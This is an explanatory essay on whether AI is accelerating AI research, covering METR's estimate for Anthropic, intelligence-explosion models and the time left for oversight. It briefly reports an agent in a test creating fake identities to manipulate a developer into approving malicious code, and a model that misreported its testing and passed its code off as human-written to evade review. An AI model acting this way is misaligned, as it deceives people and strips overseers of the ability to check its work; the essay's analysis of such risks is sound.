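Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few scores link the internal tests to the public ones, so the two indexes aren't directly comparable. An analyst looks for acceleration by plotting ability against time and fitting two straight lines that meet at a bend. If models gained 10 points a year before the bend and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration is 19 divided by 10, or 1.9.

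METR put the bend in October 2025. These are its results, as Bot Mutiny reports them:

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times |

The overall judgment compares the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and covers only well-specified tasks. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), quotes METR's finding that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it, and mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

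The figure for all developers fits METR's conclusion least well. METR suggests two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do, which would make its scores the better guide. Scores on many of the tests are also close to the maximum, where a few questions can change a model's estimated ability a lot.

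### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before and the causes simply add up, it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training isn't the cause, and it thinks that factors other than AI played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

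The public can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

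A company can reasonably keep this from its competitors, but readers then have to rely on METR's judgment. METR disclosed that criticizing redactions could make it lose access to companies in the future. It also disclosed that one member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. The member declined the offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

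METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, even though Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which might have given it a reason to exaggerate its progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it added that the overall factor might plausibly have passed 2, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The difference matters because one of Anthropic's safety thresholds also uses a factor of 2, and METR's *Review of the "Risks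 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The best alternative explanation comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, who points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's pace of progress on the public index also roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. That was when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures of capability and likewise linked it to reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's jump, because agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic had no such jump in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025, so nostalgebraist suggests that the same change in training may have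 reached Anthropic a year later.

This would explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes all developers. It is also partly compatible with METR's account, in which other factors helped start the acceleration and AI is now the main thing sustaining it. A one-time change in training method, however, would leave Anthropic improving at a faster but steady rate. If AI's help is the cause and keeps getting better, the rate should keep rising, and other companies with similar agents should speed up too. One year of data is too little to distinguish the two explanations.

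Internal models make the question harder for outsiders to answer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that released models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that reading no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR's result didn't surprise Mowshowitz, but others had expected much less. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

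### From faster progress to faster researchers

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two if METR is right. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted material.

Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the total from two units to four requires better algorithms to contribute three units, triple what they did before.

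Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, then under a standard economic formula, progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling progress without more computing power would therefore take nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty in the earlier steps, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much labor, then raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. She notes that Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models.

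That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the employees' figure has the same problems as the March poll and Cotra's result depends heavily on how much labor matters relative to experiments. If labor counted for two thirds and experiments for one third, tripling progress in algorithms would take only about five times the labor. She calls her estimate very uncertain.

The calculation helps explain why an eightfold rise in code and a fourfold rise in reported output have not transformed the pace of research. Much of the work consists of waiting for experiments, so a large gain in labor can lead to a much smaller gain in the finished model.

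### OpenAI and Google

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. The two titles roughly match the distinction Anthropic draws. An intern carries out work that a supervisor has chosen, while a researcher is also expected to know what is worth doing.

Google has a smaller but clearer example of a model improving its successors. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. One target was code that multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's own training. AlphaEvolve made that code 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

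One percent is much less than a doubling, but Google could measure it with a clock instead of estimating how the work would have gone without AI. AlphaEvolve could make this improvement because engineers gave it a program to speed up and an objective test. A research organization also has to decide which parts of training are worth improving, and most of its ideas don't come with such a test.

### What people still do

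People at Anthropic choose nearly all the goals, while Claude increasingly decides how to reach them. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to abandon an approach. In April 2026, a team of Claude agents carried out a safety research project and designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules.

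Anthropic argues that Claude can speed up AI research even while people still choose the problems. It is responding to the objection that choosing the problem is the part that counts, and that a company whose people still do it is only using a very good tool. Anthropic says that brilliant new ideas are rare in AI and that most progress is incremental, with researchers making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is good at that work. If people spend their time only on choosing directions, each of them can direct far more work than before, so research speeds up even if Claude's judgment never improves. The company also suspects that judgment is one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire.

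The first part of this reply is convincing, and METR's estimate supports it. There is little evidence for the second part. In the test with 129 detours, models suggested the next step in an investigation that a person had already chosen to pursue. Doing that well is useful, but it is a different skill from choosing which questions are worth investigating.

This work is recursive, by the definition used for the Gödel machines, if each Claude model is better than the last at helping to produce the next one, and the evidence suggests that it is. It still falls short of full recursive self-improvement. Chan and Huamani quote METR's understanding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might, and METR found no bottleneck that would stop the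 acceleration.

People also define success through tests, scoring rules and their own judgment of the results, although Claude models now grade some of the work. The code Claude writes stays in Anthropic's codebase, where an engineer can read it and undo a change. Its effects also end up in the weights of the next model, and nobody can read or undo them there.

Claude now writes code faster than Anthropic's engineers can read it, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer therefore reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. Expert engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer helps, but it would have let the other two thirds through. One employee described days when everything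 breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

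## The argument that self-improvement leaves less time for oversight

The bottleneck in Anthropic's code review is a small example of what people feared long before language models existed, that machines would improve faster than people could check them. The argument usually starts from a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War.

### From Good's machine to the current argument

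*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He added a condition that many quotations leave out, which is that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Gizmodo). He still wanted people to build one soon, because he thought human survival depended on it.

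His argument doesn't show that each improvement would come faster than the last, which an explosion requires. Even a machine that is smarter than people and can design a better machine may need longer for each new design, since the easy improvements come first.

Some company leaders now say the explosion has begun. In August 2026, the Axios article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI saying "we are now, like, in the singularity". The singularity is a common name for the point when machines start to speed up their own development. The article also noted that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers.

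The current safety argument can do without ultraintelligent machines. It has four premises:

1. AI speeds up the development of AI.
2. Some of the new skills are ones nobody specified, so tests written in advance can miss them.
3. People's ability to review, understand and correct AI systems does not speed up as much.
4. Companies use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can examine them.

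If all four are true, people have less time to find and fix a problem before it affects the next model or the outside world.

The earlier cases support each premise to some degree. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Claude Mythos Preview became an expert at breaking into software as a by-product of general training, although testers were looking for that skill. People needed nearly a month to check the AES attack that the model had found in a week.

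*When AI Builds AI* supports the fourth premise, finding that companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them. The January 2026 report covers a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. A model used only inside a company can still affect people outside it. Axios describes a test, with unusually loose restrictions, in which an Anthropic agent created fake identities and tried to manipulate a real software developer into approving malicious code. No known harm resulted.

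### Three kinds of time

"Less time for oversight" can mean three different things, and AI progress affects them differently.

**The time between capability levels** is how long people have with one generation of models before a more capable one arrives. Suppose a company produces a new model every 26 weeks, and a thorough evaluation takes six weeks. Each cycle has time for four evaluations, so testers can find a fault, wait for a correction and test again, with some room for failure. If development runs four times as fast, the cycle shrinks to 6.5 weeks, which leaves time for only one evaluation.

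| Speed of development | Length of a cycle | Complete six-week evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26 weeks | 4 |
| 2 times | 13 weeks | 2 |
| 4 times | 6.5 weeks | 1 |
| 5 times | 5.2 weeks | 0 |

A company could instead keep its 26-week cycle and put four times as much progress into each model. Testers would still have time for four evaluations, but each model would differ much more from the last, and their old tests would be a worse guide to it.

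**How long a new skill goes unnoticed** depends mostly on how hard people look for it. If it takes ten weeks to discover a skill nobody tested for, developers in the 26-week cycle still have 16 weeks to respond before the next model. In the 6.5-week cycle, one successor is finished by then and another is more than half built, possibly with help from the model that has the unnoticed skill.

**The time before use** is the company's choice. Fast development doesn't force a company to use a model the day it is ready, though waiting may put it behind competitors. The time also differs between groups of users. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review, six weeks before the company announced it. An outside evaluation in those six weeks would have come before public use but after internal use had begun, when a model can already start to shape its successor.

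Self-improvement could leave less time for oversight even without an intelligence explosion. If development settled at four times its old speed, each cycle would have room for only one evaluation. The problem would be worse if the speed kept rising, because any evaluation of fixed length would eventually take longer than a cycle. Economists have tried to work out when development would keep accelerating.

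### When would progress keep getting faster?

Eth and Davidson (2025) present the best-known model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They assume that AI does all AI research and that the number of computer chips stays fixed. Better software then lets the same chips do more research, which leads to still better software. But each improvement is harder to find than the last.

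Which force is stronger depends on the returns to research, $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient, efficiency has doubled twice, so $r$ is 2. Progress accelerates if $r$ is greater than 1.

To see why, take the case where $r$ is 2. Total effort has to grow by only about 41% for efficiency to double. After each doubling, the AI researchers get through twice as much work per month, while the amount of work needed for the next doubling has grown by only 41%. The next doubling therefore takes about 71% as long. In general, and ignoring any waste when many researchers work in parallel, each doubling takes

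$$2^{\,1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next three look like this:

| Returns to research ($r$) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

Taken literally, the top row reaches infinity in about 41 months. Nobody expects that, because software must eventually reach physical limits, but a lot could happen before it does. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, a possibility Good overlooked.

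Eth and Davidson's model treats research as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion. If only efficiency improves, the company gets a vast number of AI researchers who are all stuck on the tasks they can't do. AI that improves only in capability can do nearly everything, but a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

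Tadepalli used past progress to estimate the returns on capability and on efficiency. He got 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both central estimates are above 1, though the one for efficiency is only slightly above. He then ran simulations that drew each uncertain input at random, and 49% of them ended in a self-sustaining acceleration. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress ended that way, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

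So the 49% figure mostly reflects how little is known. It also gives little information about speed, because an acceleration can be self-sustaining and still be slow enough for people to follow. In the simple formula above, returns of 1.07 would make each doubling only about 4% quicker than the last. The doubling time would halve only after some 15 doublings, when efficiency would have grown more than 30,000-fold.

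Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is strong enough today to sustain itself. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7. On their figures, doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort, which works out to about 15% more research productivity per point.

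They roughly estimate that each point actually raises research productivity by 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and 9% is the average gain per point if AI was no help at the start and made researchers four times as productive by the end, as the company's poll suggested. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by a little under half, which isn't enough.

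Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But the 9% gain per point is an average over more than a year, during which the gain was probably rising. To average 15% over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold. Anthropic employees informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from newer internal models, but those models are presumably also higher on the index, so the gain per point could still be below 15%.

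### Amdahl's law

A familiar rule from computer engineering sets a limit on the speedup. If a share $p$ of a job goes $s$ times as fast and the rest goes at its old speed, the whole job goes faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Suppose AI speeds up 90% of the work of building a model by a factor of ten. The overall speedup is $1/(0.1+0.09)$, or about 5.3, because the other 10% takes as long as before. Speeding up the 90% by a factor of a hundred gives 9.2, and doing it instantly gives 10. Anthropic cites this rule, Amdahl's law, in explaining its code-review bottleneck. The company has run into the same problem outside engineering, where employees working with Claude now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

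The law is a good reason to distrust claims that a hundredfold gain on one task will make progress a hundred times as fast. It is much less reassuring about oversight, because even a speedup of 5.3 shortens a 26-week cycle to less than five weeks, which is too short for the six-week evaluation.

Its ceiling also moves when AI takes over more of the work. At 99% of the work, the limit is 100 instead of 10. And the law assumes that the parts of a job can't make up for one another, whereas in research they sometimes can. A team with mediocre ideas but very cheap experiments can try them all. In Tadepalli's model, where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks AI can do and $\sigma$ measures how easily tasks substitute for one another, unlimited AI labor could multiply research output by at most

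$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

With no substitution, this gives Amdahl's limit of 10 when AI can do 90% of tasks. With the value Tadepalli uses, $\sigma=0.61$, it gives about 370. The reassurance therefore depends heavily on an assumption that nobody has tested well, though the figure of 370 shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a version of the law that applies to software itself. If a training run spends half its computing on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them, the computing it needs can fall by at most half. They expect this to produce "growth spurts", periods of rapid progress that stop when the part AI can't improve accounts for most of the computing. Testers would still have to deal with a spurt, even though it wouldn't be an intelligence explosion.

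If the slow 10% consists of people reviewing what AI has done, development has to wait for review, so people stay informed. But this works only while the company requires review, and the more the rest speeds up, the more work each week of review holds up. One professor interviewed for a study of AI researchers said that once people are the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans".

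### Is computing power the bottleneck?

AI research needs people or AI systems to think of experiments, and computing power to run them. If more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, a company with a fixed stock of chips could keep speeding up its research. If it can't, millions of AI systems doing research would be stuck waiting for computing time.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for the answer in data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so a company that can substitute computing for employees should have bought a lot more computing per employee. The size of that response gives the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1,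 computing and employees can largely replace each other, and if it is below 1, each is of little use without the other.

They got two answers:

| What the model counts as an input | Elasticity | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing for research | 2.58 | Thinking can replace computing, so an explosion is possible |
| Number of experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Thinking can't replace experiments, so progress stalls without more chips |

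The second version accounts for the growth in model size, which makes a realistic experiment on a leading model more expensive even if chips have become cheaper. The estimated elasticity is below zero, which is impossible in theory, so Whitfill and Wu read it as about zero. That would mean extra researchers achieve nothing unless experiments increase too, and a software-only explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

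They don't claim to know which version is right. They had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. The exact fraction doesn't affect the result, but a change in it over the years would, especially in the second version. Ho and Whitfill (2025) say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that flawed data and models are the main reason experts still disagree. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and computing to see what happens, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much further they would get with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

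If the pessimistic answer is right and computing is the bottleneck, there would be no explosion on fixed hardware. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing grows about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable models bring in money for more chips. Progress would then depend on how fast companies can build. Construction is fast, but people outside the companies can see it and obstruct it. At least 20 data center projects in the United States were canceled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

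### What the formal arguments rule out

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a program that proposes changes to itself and a gate that must accept or reject each one within a finite time. It proves that, in the general case, no gate can accept every real improvement and reject every false one. The difficulty comes from proposals that refer to themselves or to the gate. For example, an update could run the gate on its own code, then work badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision would be wrong. Hiding the gate from the proposer or adding some randomness to it doesn't remove the problem.

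Restrictions such as time limits, a fixed number of candidates or a limited language for writing updates make correct gates possible again. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. A system can still improve, but it can only approach the best possible version of itself because it can't fully certify its own future reasoning.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues more concretely that if a model both writes its own training data and judges the results, it has no independent check on its errors, which build up as they do in model collapse. A proof checker, a running program or a laboratory experiment provides that check, even if the model generates nearly all the text it trains on. Broad self-improvement is harder because the evaluator has to improve too.

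These results rule out a machine that improves without limit and without outside feedback, which no company is trying to build. Anthropic's models learn from programs that run or crash, from experiments and from customers, so the proofs don't rule out the kind of progress METR measured. They arguably make the case for worry slightly stronger. If no general test for accepting changes is perfect, a company has to choose between rejecting some real improvements and accepting some changes that only look like improvements, and under competition it will be tempted to accept them.

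### Does oversight speed up too?

The most hopeful reply to the argument is that the third premise is false. If AI can do AI research, it can also do safety research and help with testing. If that help cuts a six-week evaluation to a week and a half, the evaluation can be run four times in a 6.5-week cycle, as many times as before the cycle got shorter.

Anthropic has tried this on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that are better than they are at the task in question. To study this now, researchers have a small, weak model teach a stronger one and see how much of the stronger model's ability comes through despite the teacher's mistakes. The measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

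$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{student's best possible score}-\text{weak teacher's score}}$$

The best possible score is the one the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap between them.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Claude agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97%. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes nine agents, each with its own workspace, a vague starting direction, and access to a shared forum and a server that scored its attempts. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues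 conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical.

The comparison favors the agents, which had perhaps seven times as many working hours as the people. But that advantage is realistic, since a company can buy another 800 agent hours much more easily than it can hire researchers. A bigger weakness is that the teacher and student were small open models, with about half a billion and four billion weights, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to the models Anthropic sells. The agents also had a score to raise. Self-improving systems have always done best when they have one, and most questions about whether a model is safe don't come with a score.

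Agents that can only raise a score could still ease the shortage of safety researchers. Wen and colleagues say that the field has far more exciting directions than people to work on them. But the argument about time for oversight is mostly about failures that nobody has yet learned to measure.

Choosing what to work on is harder for AI. In Anthropic's test of research judgment, the models' suggestions beat a researcher's choice only about 20% of the time when that choice was strong. So AI may multiply the number of safety experiments without helping much to choose the useful ones, and people would have to sort through the results.

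People also have to be able to trust the AI that does this work. Anthropic thinks that well-behaved models might find safety methods that people haven't. But it warns that the rare misbehavior of today's models could become more frequent and less well understood as those models build their successors. It also warns that people might be unable to build and verify the tools needed to tell which is happening. The third premise is false only if AI helps oversight as much as it helps development and people can check that help.

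Amdahl's law applies to oversight as well. Suppose half of the six-week evaluation is running tests, which AI can do ten times as fast, and the other half is people reading, arguing and deciding. The evaluation now takes 3.3 weeks, but two rounds would take 6.6 weeks, just too long for the 6.5-week cycle. Some parts of oversight can't be hurried at all. Anthropic points out that no amount of intelligence makes it possible to hold an election sooner than a constitution allows. Similarly, if a legislature needs two years to pass a law, giving its advisers better software won't shorten that time.

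There is also less of this work to speed up. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and found only 60 about theory, limits or safety, compared with 139 about automating research. They found that the most neglected topic was measurement good enough for regulators.

### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven came from a search of published papers, eight from conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, partly from a training program for AI safety researchers. This group probably has a larger share of people who take the subject seriously than the profession as a whole, so the proportions shouldn't be read as poll results.

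Twenty of the 25 interviewees called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their two most common reasons closely match the argument. In 18 interviews, people said it would make every other AI risk worse, and in 17 they feared that development would outrun society's ability to understand or control it, which the paper calls "adaptation lag". Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But people raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews and mentioned limits on computing in 11, so many of those who thought the risk was serious were also unsure that growth would be explosive. These views are consistent, because ordinary acceleration is enough to cause the lag.

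Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while those at universities more often saw major obstacles. Company staff said they had seen firsthand how earlier objections turned out wrong, and skeptics pointed out that the companies have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

The interviews also bear on the fourth premise. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for people who expected such models to be increasingly reserved for internal use. A former employee of a leading company guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' pay, in which case renting the model to customers would be a waste. A startup founder disagreed, since the companies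 need to raise about $20 billion a year and investors want to see revenue. So far the evidence favors the founder, because the companies still sell strong models, though Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview shows that a company may also withhold a model for safety reasons.

Participants in CSET's workshop, held a month before the interviews began, did not agree on whether progress would accelerate or level off. According to the workshop report, people disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new data can fit both views. This has happened to some extent with METR's estimate. Some readers attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents, and others to a change in training methods. CSET concludes that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out, and that this is a reason to prepare now.

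Most of these opinions date from before Mythos Preview, and forecasts have changed since. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study in which the typical expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing (the amount of computing combined with the efficiency of the software) would triple its pace by 2029. The typical superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, gave an 8% chance. In May 2026, Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. As one of Anthropic's founders, he has better information than most people but also a larger stake in the answer.

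### Improving together, or slowing down

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) argues that self-improvement is the wrong goal. It proposes that developers build AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing the problem to running the experiments, and measure it by how well people and AI do together. People would then learn as the systems learned, instead of having little time to understand a finished successor. The paper argues that this would be safer than full automation and would produce better AI sooner.

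The proposed partnership suits what people and AI systems can currently do. In the weak-to-strong project, the agents were far better at working through experiments, but according to Anthropic, people are still better at choosing which problems matter. The partnership would also keep someone involved who understood why changes were made.

It is less clear that the partnership would last. Involving a person helps the research only as long as they contribute more than the delay they cause, and every improvement in AI judgment makes that less likely. Past that point, a company would be keeping people involved for safety alone, which would slow its work, and its competitors might not do the same. Weston and Foerster offer a direction for research but no experiment that shows how long people would remain useful. A person can also read only so many results in a day, and better AI doesn't remove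 that limit.

The other way to get more time is to slow AI development. Anthropic says it would probably be good for the world if people could do this to deal with the technology's consequences, and that it expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It doubts that stopping alone would do much more than change who is in front. Verification is difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever secretly continues during a pause could take the lead. Countries have built inspection systems for dangerous technologies before, but it took them decades. Developers and governments would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

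## Company thresholds and proposed laws on self-improving AI

A pause needs an agreed trigger, and AI companies have been setting triggers for their own models since 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each promise extra precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability in AI research. They define that level partly by whether a model could do their researchers' jobs and partly by how much faster AI is improving. Lawmakers are further behind, though under EU law the ability to learn new tasks is one reason to supervise a model more closely. A draft bill in the US Congress would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

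### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, is the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Its threshold for automated research has two versions, and meeting either is enough. One is that Claude models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

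- Models are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best stretch of three or more model generations before AI contributed much.
- Automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.
- If the trend continues, progress will probably speed up even more.

"Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, the combined gain would be 81-fold. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

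METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is almost exactly at this threshold. But the estimate doesn't establish whether the company has crossed it, because METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when AI was already helping. And if the acceleration came from a one-time change in training methods, it wouldn't meet the third condition.

Anthropic says it hasn't crossed the threshold. In June, it reported in the system card for Mythos 5 that the model wasn't close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones, and was only about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. As evidence, it described mistakes the model had made at work. The model reported a software release as healthy without checking properly, said it had tested something end to end when it hadn't, and tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid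 a second review. These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a researcher, but the last one also shows that a model can try to evade oversight while still well below the threshold.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic still put the speedup from AI at less than double. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, but wasn't slowing development in general. In September, Anthropic still said that its newest model, Mythos 5.1, was well below its human researchers.

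### What happens if Anthropic crosses it

Crossing the threshold wouldn't automatically stop development. Anthropic's plan for that point includes doing ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and having other AI systems search the logs for problems, systematically testing Claude's behavior, and producing a risk report that at least one outside expert reviews.

Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with a comparable model can make that argument, and Anthropic hasn't matched their precautions. Neither situation covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which is when people would most need the time a delay would provide. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but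 doesn't promise to.

Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It also asks outside reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report. None of these deadlines requires Anthropic to hold a model back while people read these documents. In the earlier example, doubling the speed cut each model generation from 26 weeks to 13, so a report every six months would cover two generations.

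Under its original policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

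### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognize this level by either a superhuman AI research scientist or several months of progress at a rate of one generation's worth of improvement about every four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

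OpenAI requires tighter security at the High level. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development even if it doesn't plan to release the model, and it would halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified them.

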